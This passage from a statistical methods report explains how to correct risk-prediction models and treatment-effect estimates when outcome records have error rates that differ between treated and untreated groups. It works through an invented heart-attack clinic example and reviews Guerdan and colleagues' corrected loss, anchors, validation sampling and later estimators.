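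The measure of need also has errors because it relies on recorded diagnoses of chronic conditions. A patient who rarely sees a doctor will have low costs and few diagnoses, so the low costs will count as correct even if the patient is ill. The estimated false negative rate is therefore probably too low, especially for patients outside the programme. The programme might also have led doctors to diagnose more conditions, but Obermeyer and colleagues report checks that rule out a large effect on their health measures in the same year.

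Some evidence suggests that supervision did not raise costs. Enrolled patients accounted for 2.9% of all costs, slightly less than their share of chronic conditions. *Impact of Complex Care Management on Spending and Utilization* (Powers, Modarai and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial of a similar programme for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Total medical spending was 37% lower in the programme group than in the control group. Another randomised evaluation, *Intensive Care Management of a Complex Medicaid Population* (2022), also found lower total spending.

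But these trials are not conclusive, because most patients in the audit had commercial insurance and average spending depends heavily on a few expensive hospital stays. A programme could prevent some of those stays while its extra appointments pushed many patients with lower spending above the 55th percentile. Obermeyer and colleagues note that care management tends to increase spending on primary care and help at home.

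The re-analysis is therefore only weak evidence that enrolment caused the difference in error rates. The α₁ estimate of 0.64 describes people whom doctors had already selected, so a hospital deciding whether to enrol a typical patient should not assume that it applies. A better test would compare patients just above and just below the 97th percentile of the score. These patients have almost the same predicted costs, but their chances of enrolment differ if the automatic rule has much influence.

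### Checking a sample of records

The most direct way to estimate the error rates is to take a random sample of people who received each option and measure their outcomes again with a better method. In the invented clinic, cardiologists could examine the heart scans and test results of everyone in the sample. Among 200 untreated patients, they should find about 60 heart attacks, 24 of them missing from the record, so β₀ is 24/60 = 0.40. Of the 140 patients without a heart attack, about 7 should have a false diagnosis, so α₀ is 7/140 = 0.05.

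The sample must include people with no recorded heart attack. If the cardiologists checked only the 215 recorded heart attacks among the 1,000 untreated patients, they would find that 180, or 84%, were real, but they would not find the 120 that doctors had missed.

The clinic can still check a larger share of recorded heart attacks than of blank records, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. For example, it could check all 215 recorded heart attacks and a random fifth of the 785 blank records. The cardiologists would find about 24 missed heart attacks among the blank records. Each stands for five patients, so an estimated 120 of 300 heart attacks were missed, and β₀ is again 0.40.

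This works because the clinic knows each patient's chance of being in the sample. Often nobody knows this chance, for example when the checked records are those that someone had already queried. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that Meta uses before it relies on a proxy. It warns that weights estimated from a model of who was checked can be unstable when the sample differs greatly from the population. In one application, a scam classifier, the labelled sample was so unrepresentative that weighting could not fully correct it.

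Darmon and colleagues also treat data from different interventions as separate domains, meaning that a proxy's relation to the true outcome may differ between them. The clinic example shows why it should check both groups. Suppose it checks only untreated patients and uses their error rates for everyone. The recorded risk of 0.305 for treated patients then becomes

(0.305 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.40) = 0.464.

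The true risk is 15%. The clinic would conclude that its programme raises the risk of a heart attack from 30% to 46%. If it instead checked only treated patients and applied their error rates to the untreated, it would estimate an untreated risk of 2%.

Even a sample from both groups gives each option's error rates only for the people who received that option. In the clinic, random enrolment makes the groups alike, but where doctors choose whom to treat, the rates may not apply to other patients, for the same reason that the enrolled patients' 0.64 may not.

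### How many records to check

To estimate a rate p to within d either way, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

people to whom the rate applies. For a false negative rate, these are people who had the event.

To estimate β₀ = 0.40 to within 5 percentage points, the clinic needs 369 untreated patients with a heart attack. About 30% of untreated patients have one, so it must check 1,230 records. To estimate β₁ = 0.10 equally closely, it needs 139 treated patients with a heart attack. About 15% of treated patients have one, so it must check 927 records. The false positive rates need fewer records because most patients do not have a heart attack. The total is 2,157 records, more than the clinic has patients.

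A margin of 10 points is more realistic and requires 310 untreated patients and 234 treated ones. But if β₀ could be anywhere between 0.30 and 0.50, the corrected untreated risk could range from 25% to 37%, even if the clinic knows α₀ and the recorded risk exactly.

If the clinic wants only the average risk, it does not need the error rates. The true outcomes of the 310 untreated patients give an estimate of 30%, accurate to within about 5 points. The error rates become useful when the clinic wants to predict risk for many kinds of patients and can check only a few of each kind. It can then train a model on all the records and use the error rates to correct the model's estimates.

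When an outcome is rare, the clinic has to check many more records. If 1% of untreated patients had a heart attack, it would have to check 36,900 records to estimate β₀ to within 5 percentage points.

### Using knowledge of the true risk

A developer who cannot check enough records may still know the true risk for some group of people. Guerdan and colleagues call this an anchor assumption. Within each option, recorded risk is a linear function of true risk, so two points on the line determine both error rates. If two groups have true risks r and s, and recorded risks q and u, then

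1 − α − β = (q − u) / (r − s),

and α = q − (1 − α − β) × r.

Anchors are useful only if people's risks vary. Suppose the clinic also serves many other kinds of patients. The proxy has the same error rates for them, and their untreated risks range from 0 to 1 and average 0.30.

| Anchor | What the developer must know | What it gives for untreated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Some patients have a true risk of 0 | The lowest recorded risk is α₀ = 0.05 |
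| Maximum | Some patients have a true risk of 1 | The highest recorded risk is 1 − β₀ = 0.60 |
| Base rate | The average true risk is 0.30 | An equation that links α₀ and β₀ |

With a minimum anchor and a base rate, the clinic can work out β₀ from the average recorded risk of 0.215:

0.215 = 0.05 × 0.70 + (1 − β₀) × 0.30.

False diagnoses account for 0.035 of the recorded risk, which leaves 0.18 for real heart attacks. The record therefore contains 0.18 / 0.30 = 60% of real heart attacks, so β₀ is 0.40.

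The developer may also know one error rate from an earlier study. Guerdan and colleagues prove that any two of these pieces of information are enough to determine both error rates, with two exceptions. A minimum anchor combined with a known α gives only α, and a maximum anchor combined with a known β gives only β.

Anchors have to hold for each option separately, which makes base rates easy to misuse. A survey of all the clinic's patients might find that 22.5% had a heart attack, but that rate combines treated and untreated patients. If the clinic used it as the untreated base rate, it would estimate β₀ at 0.22 instead of 0.40.

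The recorded rate must also describe the same people as the base rate. Suppose doctors had enrolled mostly high-risk patients, so that the untreated patients had an average true risk of 0.20 and a recorded risk of 0.16. If the clinic compared 0.16 with the base rate of 0.30 for all patients, it would estimate β₀ at 0.58. To avoid this, it should predict the recorded risk without treatment for every patient, treated or not, and average those predictions.

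### When an anchor is wrong

For many outcomes, nobody is certain to have the event. Suppose the highest true untreated risk among the clinic's patients is 0.85. The highest recorded risk is then 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.85 = 0.5175. A developer who assumes that this belongs to a patient with a true risk of 1 will estimate β₀ at 0.4825, and the corrected risk for a typical patient will be

(0.215 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.4825) = 0.353.

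The true value is 0.30. If the estimate of α is right, this mistake divides every true risk by the highest true risk, so here it makes every estimate 18% too high.

The highest risks in real data can be about this low. Guerdan and colleagues studied data from Oregon, where a lottery gave some people the chance to enrol in public health insurance. They treated a recorded diagnosis of a chronic condition as the true outcome so they could check the anchors. The highest estimated risk was about 0.85 for people who lost the lottery and 0.81 for people who won. The lowest was almost exactly 0 in both groups, which made the minimum anchor reasonable. The maximum anchor was not reasonable, and models that relied on it performed poorly.

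The maximum anchor is particularly doubtful for an intervention that works well, because few people will remain at very high risk. Suppose the clinic's programme keeps everyone's risk at or below 0.50. With a maximum anchor for each option, the typical patient's untreated risk of 0.30 is estimated as 0.353, and the treated risk of 0.15 is estimated as 0.30. The programme would seem to lower this patient's risk by only 15%, when it actually halves it.

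A minimum anchor can also fail, because the lowest true untreated risk may not be 0. If it is 0.05, the clinic will estimate α₀ at 0.0775. With a correct base rate, the average corrected risk is still 0.30, but the estimates are too spread out. A true risk of 0.10 is estimated as 0.06, and a true risk of 0.60 as 0.66.

Guerdan and colleagues suggest that patients in whom a highly accurate test has ruled out a condition could serve as a minimum anchor. But doctors who have seen the test result are less likely to record a false diagnosis. The false positive rate for these patients could therefore be lower than for everyone else, even though their true risk is 0.

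The lowest and highest recorded risks are also hard to estimate because they come from a fitted model, whose most extreme predictions may be extreme partly by chance. To limit this, Guerdan and colleagues fit the model on one part of the data, look for the extremes in another part, then swap the parts and average the results. If the developer can identify a group with no risk, the share of that group with a recorded event is a steadier estimate of α than the single lowest prediction.

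Nobody can confirm an anchor without observing the true outcome, but a developer with three anchors can check whether they agree. In the example with a highest true risk of 0.85, the minimum and maximum anchors imply an average untreated risk of 0.353. If the known base rate were 0.30, the developer would know that the anchors disagree, but not which one is wrong.

### Borrowing error rates from other data

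Sometimes the developer's data contain only the record, but another dataset contains both the record and the true outcome. *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes* (Rambachan, Singh and Viviano, 2024) explains when the two datasets can be combined, for outcomes that researchers observe through satellites or mobile phones. One experiment in India paid randomly chosen farmers not to burn their fields after harvest. The researchers had satellite images of the fields but no reliable ground measurements of burning at the right time. Separate spot checks had linked satellite images to what inspectors saw on the ground.

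Rambachan and colleagues' main assumption is measurement stability. In the terms used here, people with the same true outcome, option and characteristics must have the same chance of a recorded event in both datasets. The outcome's frequency and the treatment's effect can differ between the datasets.

For a yes-or-no record, with no other characteristics and a treatment that affects the record only through the outcome, their formula reduces to

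effect on the outcome = (recorded risk with treatment − recorded risk without it) / (1 − α − β).

The numerator comes from the developer's own data and the denominator from the other dataset. This is the earlier formula for equal error rates, solved for the true effect.

The share of recorded events that are real depends on how common the event is. A model trained on the other dataset to predict the true outcome from the record can therefore be inaccurate on the developer's own data if the event is more or less common there. About half of the papers with remotely sensed outcomes in leading economics journals from 2015 to 2024 used this approach.

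Suppose another hospital's untreated patients have the same error rates as the clinic's, but only 10% of them have a heart attack. At that hospital, 57% of untreated patients with a diagnosis and 4.5% of those without one actually had a heart attack. If the clinic applied these percentages to its own untreated patients, of whom 21.5% have a diagnosis, it would estimate their risk at 16%. Using the other hospital's α and β instead gives the correct 30%.

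In the crop-burning experiment, Rambachan and colleagues estimate that the common method understates the effect of the payments by 47%. That figure depends on their assumptions, because they had no data on true outcomes for the farmers in the experiment.

They tested their method in another experiment, which introduced electronic payment cards for public benefits in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Surveys and administrative data had measured poverty in all 291 sub-districts, but the researchers used these measurements for only 136, none of which had received the cards early. For the other 155, they relied on satellite data, together with data from villages outside the study. The estimated effects on three measures of poverty were close to those from the full data, and the differences were not statistically significant. This is encouraging evidence that borrowed measurements can work.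 The cards were unlikely to change a satellite image except by changing how poor a village was, although a test for one of the three measures gave a slight indication that they had changed it in other ways.

Many of the decisions in this report do affect the record directly. Rambachan and colleagues show that a developer can still borrow error rates from another dataset if it includes both treated and untreated people, with the true outcome and the record for each person. The developer can then estimate the error rates under each option separately. Treatment need not be randomly assigned in the other dataset, but the error rates under each option must be the same in both datasets.

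If the other dataset contains only untreated people, the developer has to assume that treatment does not affect the record directly, which is false for the clinic. Dividing the difference in recorded risk by the untreated patients' 0.55 gives (0.305 − 0.215) / 0.55, or about 0.16. By this estimate, the programme raises the risk of a heart attack by 16 percentage points, when it actually lowers it by 15.

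Measurement stability is also easier to defend for satellites than for medical records. The same satellite can photograph two districts in the same way, but two hospitals have different doctors, equipment and coding habits. In Davidson and colleagues' review of European records, the share of heart attacks missing from the record ranged from 3% to 44% across studies. A developer should therefore prefer data from a place with similar recording practices, and check at least a small local sample.

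Rambachan and colleagues also suggest a way to test their assumptions when the record is rich, such as an image. If the assumptions hold, different ways of summarising the image should give about the same estimated effect. This test doesn't work for a single yes-or-no diagnosis, because there is only one way to summarise it.

### Combining several imperfect records

When no accurate measurement exists, a developer may be able to compare several inaccurate ones. The three-label method in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* assumes that the labels' errors are independent among items with the same true label and observed features.

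Three records can be enough because they supply as many separate facts as there are unknowns. For similar patients under one option, three yes-or-no records have three false positive rates and three false negative rates, which together with the true risk make seven unknowns. The records have eight possible combinations of yes and no, and the shares of patients with each combination must add up to 1, so the data supply seven separate facts. Two records supply only three facts for five unknowns. The developer must also assume that the records are better than guesswork, since otherwise the developer cannot tell which patients had the event.

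Independence is a strong assumption for medical records. The clinic might use diagnoses, blood tests and prescriptions, but a patient who never sees a doctor will have none of these. Suppose that 30% of untreated patients who have a heart attack never see a doctor, and that each record contains 90% of the heart attacks among those who do, with no false positives. Each record then misses 37% of all heart attacks in untreated patients. The method would estimate that each misses only 10%, because it would count the patients who never saw a doctor as healthy. A fourth record allows a statistical test of independence, but the test would not help here if that record also depended on a visit to the doctor.

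This mistake would leave the estimate of β₁ nearly right, because enrolled patients have regular appointments and few of their heart attacks would be missing from all three records. But the estimate of β₀ would be much too low, which would make the programme look less effective than it is.

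## Training a model that corrects for treatment and measurement together

A developer who knows the error rates under each option can correct a model's estimates after training it. In the clinic example, a model trained on untreated patients estimates a recorded risk of 0.215 for a typical patient, and the formula for true risk corrects this to 0.30. But the correction can produce impossible values. If the model estimates a recorded risk of 0.03 for a healthy patient, which is below the false positive rate of 0.05, the corrected risk is about −0.04.

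In their 2023 paper, Guerdan and colleagues build the correction into training, so the model learns the true risk directly and its estimates stay between 0 and 1. The procedure also adjusts for how past decision-makers chose whom to treat.

### The algorithm in four steps

To estimate everyone's risk under option t, the developer does the following:

1. Divide the records at random into three parts.
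2. In the first part, estimate the proxy's error rates under option t, αₜ and βₜ, for example from anchors.
3. In the second part, train a model that predicts from people's characteristics whether they received the intervention. Its predictions are the estimated propensities.
4. In the third part, keep only the people who received option t and train the risk model on them. The training uses a corrected loss, which allows for errors in the record, and weights that make these people represent everyone.

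The developer then repeats the procedure for the other option. Using a separate part of the records for each step stops chance patterns in one step from influencing the next, but it leaves each step with only a third of the records. A second version of the algorithm rotates the parts so that every record contributes to every step. Developers who have already checked a sample of records can use the error rates from that sample in step 2 instead of anchors.

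### The corrected loss

A loss measures how bad a prediction was, and training adjusts a model to minimize its average loss. A common choice is the log loss, which for a predicted risk f is −ln(f) when the event happens and −ln(1 − f) when it does not. A prediction of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 if the patient has a heart attack and 2.30 if not.

Let ℓ₁ be the loss for a given prediction if the event happened and ℓ₀ the loss if it did not. A model trained on the uncorrected record uses ℓ₁ for every patient with a diagnosis, including those whose diagnosis is false. Natarajan and colleagues replaced these losses in 2013 with two mixtures, one for each value of the record:

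if the record shows an event, L₁ = [(1 − α) × ℓ₁ − β × ℓ₀] / (1 − α − β)

if it shows none, L₀ = [(1 − β) × ℓ₀ − α × ℓ₁] / (1 − α − β).

Guerdan and colleagues use the same formulas with the error rates for the option in question.

The mixtures work because they average out to the right loss. Someone who had the event has it on record with probability 1 − β, so their average corrected loss is

(1 − β) × L₁ + β × L₀ = [((1 − α)(1 − β) − αβ) × ℓ₁ + (β(1 − β) − β(1 − β)) × ℓ₀] / (1 − α − β).

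The multiplier of ℓ₁ simplifies to 1 − α − β and the multiplier of ℓ₀ to 0, which leaves ℓ₁. For someone who did not have the event, the same steps give

α × L₁ + (1 − α) × L₀ = ℓ₀.

Averaged over many people, the corrected loss on the record therefore equals the ordinary loss on the true outcome, even though nobody observed the true outcome. The proof assumes that everyone under the option who has the same true outcome also has the same error rates.

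With the clinic's error rates, the mixtures are as follows.

| Patient | Multiplier of ℓ₁ (heart attack) | Multiplier of ℓ₀ (no heart attack) |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated, diagnosis | 1.73 | −0.73 |
| Untreated, no diagnosis | −0.09 | 1.09 |
| Treated, diagnosis | 1.14 | −0.14 |
| Treated, no diagnosis | −0.29 | 1.29 |

The middle column works like a count of heart attacks. Each untreated patient with a diagnosis counts as 1.73 heart attacks, to make up for the ones doctors missed, and each untreated patient without a diagnosis counts as −0.09, to remove the false diagnoses. The 215 diagnosed patients count as 371 heart attacks and the other 785 as −71, which gives the true total of 300. The same calculation gives 150 for treated patients.

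### Why the estimates become noisier

The correction for untreated patients divides by 1 − 0.05 − 0.40 = 0.55, which magnifies chance variation. Among 1,000 untreated patients, the recorded share of heart attacks has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and dividing by 0.55 raises this to 2.4. Measuring the true outcome in the same patients would give a standard error of 1.4. To get the same precision as with perfect measurement, the clinic therefore needs about 2.7 times as many untreated patients and about 3.4 times as many treated ones.

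The problem gets worse as the sum of the two error rates approaches 1. If they added up to 0.9, the clinic would divide by 0.1. Natarajan and colleagues prove a limit on how far a model trained this way can fall short of the best available one, and that limit contains the same divisor.

The negative terms can also cause overfitting. The ordinary log loss is never negative, but the corrected loss for an untreated patient with a diagnosis is about −3.3 at a predicted risk of 99%, and it keeps falling as the prediction approaches 100%. A very flexible model can therefore lower its training loss by memorising which patients have a diagnosis and predicting a risk near 100% for all of them, although about one in six of these diagnoses is false. The developer should limit how closely the model can fit the training data and check the corrected loss on records not used for training.

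Natarajan and colleagues (2013) prove that the corrected log loss is still convex in the model's score, so training a simple model such as logistic regression cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Their proof relies on a symmetry that the log loss and squared loss both have. The symmetry only guarantees convexity in their paper, but the 2023 paper describes it as a condition for the corrected loss to lead to the best predictor.

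### Weighting the people who received the option

The corrected loss accounts for errors in the record, but the people who received an option may still differ from everyone else. Suppose the clinic has two kinds of patients, 1,000 of each, and doctors enrolled 20% of the first kind and 80% of the second. The untreated group then contains 800 patients of the first kind and 200 of the second.

The weight for people with characteristics x is their share of the whole population divided by their share of those who received option t. By Bayes' rule, this is

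w(x) = p(x) / p(x | T = t) = P(T = t) / P(T = t | X = x).

Half of all these patients were untreated, so P(T = 0) is 0.5. The weight is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 for untreated patients of the first kind and 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 for those of the second. The 800 untreated patients of the first kind then count as 500, as do the 200 of the second, so the two groups are balanced again.

If the three conditions for learning from past decisions hold, people with the same characteristics have the same risk under option t whether or not they received it. The weighted average of the corrected loss among those who received the option therefore equals the average loss on Yₜ* in the whole population. (One line of the published proof leaves out the condition that T = t, but the next line restores it and the result is correct.)

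Weights also add noise, because a few people can have a large influence. An average estimated from the 1,000 weighted patients in this example is only about as precise as one from 640 equally weighted patients.

The weights are not always necessary. A model flexible enough to fit both kinds of patient well would learn the same risks without them. A simpler model cannot fit both well, and without weights it will fit the first kind better because the untreated group has more of them. Weighting cannot remove hidden confounding with either model.

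### A test on artificial data

Guerdan and colleagues first tested the algorithm on artificial data, where they knew every potential outcome. Each person had a single characteristic, a number from −1 to 1. The true risks with and without the intervention followed different wavy curves, and the propensity rose from 0.15 at one end of the range to 0.85 at the other. The task was to predict the true outcome without the intervention.

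The researchers tried five pairs of error rates for untreated people and made the record error-free for treated people. The table gives the percentage of people whose outcome each model predicted correctly, averaged over ten runs with 60,000 records.

| Model | α₀ = 0, β₀ = 0.4 | α₀ = 0.1, β₀ = 0.3 | α₀ = 0.2, β₀ = 0.2 | α₀ = 0.3, β₀ = 0.1 | α₀ = 0.4, β₀ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 54 | 53 | 55 | 56 | 47 |
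| True outcomes, treatment ignored | 62 | 61 | 60 | 61 | 61 |
| Treatment separated, record uncorrected | 51 | 68 | 75 | 68 | 62 |
| Full method, estimated error rates | 69 | 66 | 67 | 68 | 65 |
| Full method, known error rates | 74 | 73 | 73 | 74 | 75 |
| True outcomes without the intervention | 77 | 77 | 77 | 77 | 77 |

When the error rates were known, the full method came close to the 77% achieved by a model trained on the outcomes it was supposed to predict. Both models that ignored treatment did much worse, and adding data beyond about 50,000 records did not improve them.

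With estimated error rates, accuracy fell to between 65% and 69%. The researchers estimated the rates using minimum and maximum anchors, assumptions that were exactly true in these data, so the fall came from the difficulty of estimating the rates. A developer without checked records could use this version. It was clearly better than the model that separated people by treatment without correcting the record in only two of the five settings, those where the record had just one kind of error. In two others, the difference could be due to chance. When the two error rates were equal, the uncorrected model was clearly better, at 75% against 67%.

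Equal error rates do so little harm here because the researchers measured accuracy by having each model predict the event when its estimated risk is above 50%. With both error rates at 0.2, a true risk of 50% becomes a recorded risk of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 50%, so the uncorrected model makes the same predictions as a perfect one. With α₀ = 0 and β₀ = 0.4, the recorded risk is only 0.6 times the true risk. The uncorrected model then predicts the event only for people whose true risk is above 83%, and its accuracy drops to 51%.

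The uncorrected model's risk estimates can be wrong despite the 75%. With both error rates at 0.2, it would estimate a true risk of 10% as 26% and a true risk of 90% as 74%. A clinic that compares these estimates with the risk under treatment could still make the wrong decision.

Without weights, the correction was 67% to 69% accurate when the error rates were known, so weighting added about 5 to 6 points. With estimated error rates, weighting made little difference. In the first setting, the unweighted version did better with estimated rates (72%) than with the true ones (67%), which suggests that some of the differences in this experiment depend on chance variation in how the neural networks trained.

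The experiment was easier than real use in two ways. Guerdan and colleagues chose the networks' settings, such as how fast they learned, by checking accuracy on true outcomes, which a developer would not have. They also never tested the method with errors under both options at once, as in the clinic. The theory covers that case, but each option would add its own noise to an estimate of the programme's benefit.

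### The Oregon lottery and a job training programme

The next tests used data from real programmes. One dataset came from Oregon's 2008 lottery for the chance to join Medicaid (the 2023 paper calls it Medicare, a different programme). Guerdan and colleagues used data on 12,994 people from single-person households, 6,189 of whom had won. They treated winning as the intervention, although only about 30% of the winners enrolled. The outcome was a diagnosis of a chronic condition over the following year, which the models predicted from 58 characteristics.

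The other data came from the National Supported Work programme, which offered job training mostly to people on low incomes. An experiment had assigned 297 people to the programme and 425 to a control group. Earlier researchers had added 2,490 people from the general population, who had higher incomes and more education. The outcome was unemployment at the end of the study.

Neither dataset had both a proxy and a better measure of the same outcome, so the researchers created measurement errors. They treated the recorded outcome as the truth and flipped some values, at known rates, for people who did not get the intervention. To imitate biased past decisions, they removed lottery winners with incomes above the federal poverty line from the Oregon training data and trained the job models partly on the general population. They then tested every model on randomised people whose outcomes they had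 left unchanged.

Nobody can observe a real person's outcome under both options, so the researchers compared each model's estimate of the average effect with the effect in the trial. Winning the Oregon lottery raised the share with a diagnosis by 1.5 percentage points, and the job programme lowered unemployment by 7.7 points. (The Oregon result may itself be an effect on the record, since people with insurance may see doctors more often.)

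When the error rates were known, the corrected models came about as close to the true effects as models trained on unflipped outcomes. The model that separated people by treatment but did not correct the flipped outcomes became much less accurate as the researchers added errors. The two models that ignored treatment always estimated an effect near zero, which was nearly right in Oregon, where the true effect is small, but wrong for the job programme.

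Weighting brought no clear gain on either dataset. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that their networks were flexible enough to learn the risks without it.

The error rate estimates depended heavily on which anchors the researchers chose. A minimum anchor combined with the base rate worked well in Oregon, but the researchers knew the base rate only because they had the true outcomes. Combinations that included the maximum anchor did badly because nobody in either dataset was certain to have the event.

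These tests are good evidence that the correction removes a known error from an average, but weak evidence about individual predictions. A model that gave all winners one risk and all losers another would pass, as long as the difference between the two was right. The researchers also gave up splitting the job data, because too few people in the programme were unemployed for the networks to train reliably on only part of the data.

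### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Statisticians have since developed several ways to account for treatment effects and outcome measurement errors together, but most estimate a treatment's average effect rather than each person's risk. These methods differ mainly in their assumptions about the errors and their sources of information about them.

The newer methods relax the assumptions of an earlier one by Shu and Yi (2019). *Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample* (2025) explains that the earlier method estimates error rates from a simple random sample of checked records and assumes the rates are the same for everyone, treated or not. Using it in the clinic would repeat the mistake of correcting both groups with pooled rates.

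Barnatchez, Josey and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *Efficient Estimation of Causal Effects Under Two-Phase Sampling* and also allow for errors in the record of who received treatment. Staff check the full charts of some patients, and models trained on those patients use all the information on record to predict everyone else's true outcome and treatment. The errors can depend on treatment and on patients' characteristics. Staff can check some kinds of record more often than others, such as those that show a rare event, provided the choice depends only on information available for every patient and every patient has some chance of selection.

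The main practical difficulty is a small checked sample. Barnatchez and colleagues derive two estimators that agree in very large samples, but found that they could give meaningfully different results when few charts had been checked. They recommend modifications that make both more stable.

Checked samples are sometimes incomplete for reasons the researchers do not control. *Estimating the average treatment effect in cluster-randomized trials with misclassified outcomes* (2025) covers a trial where clinicians' reports could be wrong and the more reliable reports from parents came from a non-random subset. The method combines both sets of reports because using only the clinicians' risks measurement error and using only the parents' risks selection bias.

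A simpler approach does not use error rates. For each group, the researcher checks a random sample, subtracts the recorded outcomes from the true ones, and adds the average difference to the group's recorded average. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that this survey method from the 1970s is the same as the basic form of prediction-powered inference, a popular technique for combining many machine-made labels with a few human ones.

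In the clinic, the average difference is +8.5 percentage points for untreated patients and −15.5 for treated ones. Adding each difference to its group's recorded risk gives the correct risks of 30% and 15%. But if the clinic checked equal numbers from both groups and pooled them, it would subtract 3.5 points from both recorded risks. The programme would still seem to raise the risk by 9 points, and Mozer proves that checking more records would never reduce this bias.

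The recorded outcome can also be too inaccurate to help. It is wrong for 18.5% of the clinic's treated patients, while only 15% of them have a heart attack. The plain version of the method would then be less precise than averaging the checked outcomes. A tuned version avoids this by giving the record less influence when it predicts the true outcome poorly.

*Proximal Causal Inference for Hidden Outcomes* (Guo, Ghassami and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no checked records. Like the three-label method described earlier, it relies on three imperfect records with independent errors, and the errors can vary with treatment and characteristics. For yes-or-no records, the method first converts each one to (Y − α) / (1 − α − β), which equals the true outcome on average. With the clinic's rates for untreated patients, this formula gives the same 1.73 and −0.09 as the corrected loss.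 The method then combines the three values in a way that still works if the estimated error rates for one record are wrong.

In a simulation with only yes-or-no variables, the true effect was about 0.59. An analysis that used one record without correction gave about 0.47. The new method's estimates were almost exactly right on average, but their variance was nearly three times that of an analysis of the true outcomes. This noise can matter a lot in small samples. In another simulation, with continuous records and a true effect of 0.45, the new method's estimates typically missed by about 0.81 with 200 people, compared with 0.30 for the uncorrected analysis. With 1,000 people, the new method was more accurate, with a typical error of 0.16 compared with 0.24.

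| Method | Source of information about errors | Can errors depend on the option? | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guerdan and colleagues | Known error rates, or two anchors for each option | Yes, but not on other characteristics | Each person's risk |
| Shu and Yi | Random checked sample | No | Average effect |
| Barnatchez and colleagues | Checked sample, chosen using recorded information | Yes | Average effect |
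| Mozer | Random checked sample from each group | Yes | Average effect |
| Guo and colleagues | Three records with independent errors | Yes | Average effect |

Some related work comes closer to individual predictions but solves a different problem. In *Treatment Policy Design in the Presence of Measurement Error*, Liu and Ghassami (2026) design rules for whom to treat when the record misstates a patient's condition before treatment, such as the severity of a disease, but they assume that the outcome is recorded correctly. *COMBO and COMMA* (2025) describes software for regressions in which the outcome's error rates vary with people's characteristics. This software could help where error rates differ among people given the same option, which violates an assumption of the 2023 method. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unreasonable in some settings, including the health-cost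 audit, and suggest combining their method with existing corrections for groups with different error rates.

The newer methods give another reason to collect checked records where possible. Shaw (2026), in *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates*, notes that corrections generally need either validation data or repeated measurements to show how the errors behave. The 2023 algorithm can use the same data because its corrected loss works with error rates from any source.

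### When the full method is worth using

A clinic that only wants to know whether its programme works on average does not need a corrected prediction model, because a checked sample from each group is enough.

A clinic also doesn't need one to rank patients by their untreated risk if the error rates are the same for all untreated patients. If it enrols everyone above a fixed cut-off, it can keep a model trained on the uncorrected records of untreated patients and move the cut-off. For example, a cut-off of 0.25 in true risk becomes 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.25, or about 0.19, in recorded risk.

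The correction is worth making when people will use the risk estimates themselves, especially to compare a patient's risk under two options. The estimated error rates do not have to be exact. Suppose the clinic knows that α₀ is 0.05 but is unsure of β₀, which is really 0.40. The corrected untreated risk will be closer to the truth than the uncorrected 0.215 if the clinic's estimate of β₀ is between about 0.18 and 0.52. A check of 310 untreated patients would usually give an estimate between 0.30 and 0.50, which is within that range.

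With a flexible model and plenty of data, correcting the estimates after training should give nearly the same answers as training with the corrected loss, and is easier. The corrected loss has a clearer advantage with simple models. A logistic regression assumes that risk follows an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, which may suit the true risk. The recorded risk for untreated patients can only range from 0.05 to 0.60, so the same curve will fit it less well.

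A developer can reasonably start without weights. Weights are more likely to help when the model is simple and past decisions depended strongly on patients' characteristics, but they become unstable if some propensities are close to 0 or 1.

The case for the full method is weakest when the error rates come only from minimum and maximum anchors. Even with exactly correct anchors and 60,000 records, the method clearly beat the simpler uncorrected model in only two of five settings, and in the real data the maximum anchor was wrong. A developer who has only these anchors should check records before adding anything to the algorithm.

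## What can be said when the errors or the true outcomes cannot be identified

The corrected model needs a value for each error rate, but a clinic may know only a range. Past doctors may also have acted on information that was not recorded, or the records may contain nothing about the target for people who received one of the options. A developer can still work out which risks fit the evidence, but to narrow them to a single value, the developer must assume something that cannot be tested with the data.

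### Error rates known only within a range

Suppose the clinic in the invented example has not checked any of its records. It judges from published studies that α₀ lies between 0 and 0.10 and β₀ between 0.20 and 0.50. The recorded risk for untreated patients is still 0.215.

The corrected risk falls as α₀ rises, because more of the recorded heart attacks are then false. It rises with β₀, because more real heart attacks are then missing. The lowest possible risk therefore combines the highest α₀ with the lowest β₀:

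(0.215 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.20) = 0.164.

The highest combines the lowest α₀ with the highest β₀:

0.215 / (1 − 0.50) = 0.43.

The same calculation works for treated patients.

| | α between | β between | Recorded risk | True risk between | Actual true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0 and 0.10 | 0.20 and 0.50 | 0.215 | 0.164 and 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Treated | 0.10 and 0.25 | 0.05 and 0.20 | 0.305 | 0.079 and 0.293 | 0.15 |

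As far as the clinic can tell, the programme's effect on the risk of a heart attack could be anywhere from a reduction of 35 percentage points to an increase of 13, so the clinic does not know whether the programme helps. The true effect is a reduction of 15 points. Sampling error widens the range further, and with 1,000 untreated patients it could add about 5 points to the upper limit of 0.43.

Wide bounds can still settle a decision. If the clinic enrols everyone whose untreated risk is above 0.15, these patients qualify whatever the error rates are. With a cut-off of 0.25, the clinic would need to know more.

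The bounds also show which rate to investigate first. If the clinic learned that α₁, the false positive rate for treated patients, is exactly 0.20, the possible effects would run from a 29-point reduction to a 1-point increase. Learning any one of the other three rates exactly would still leave a possible increase of at least 6 points. α₁ matters so much because 170 of the 305 heart attacks recorded for treated patients are false positives.

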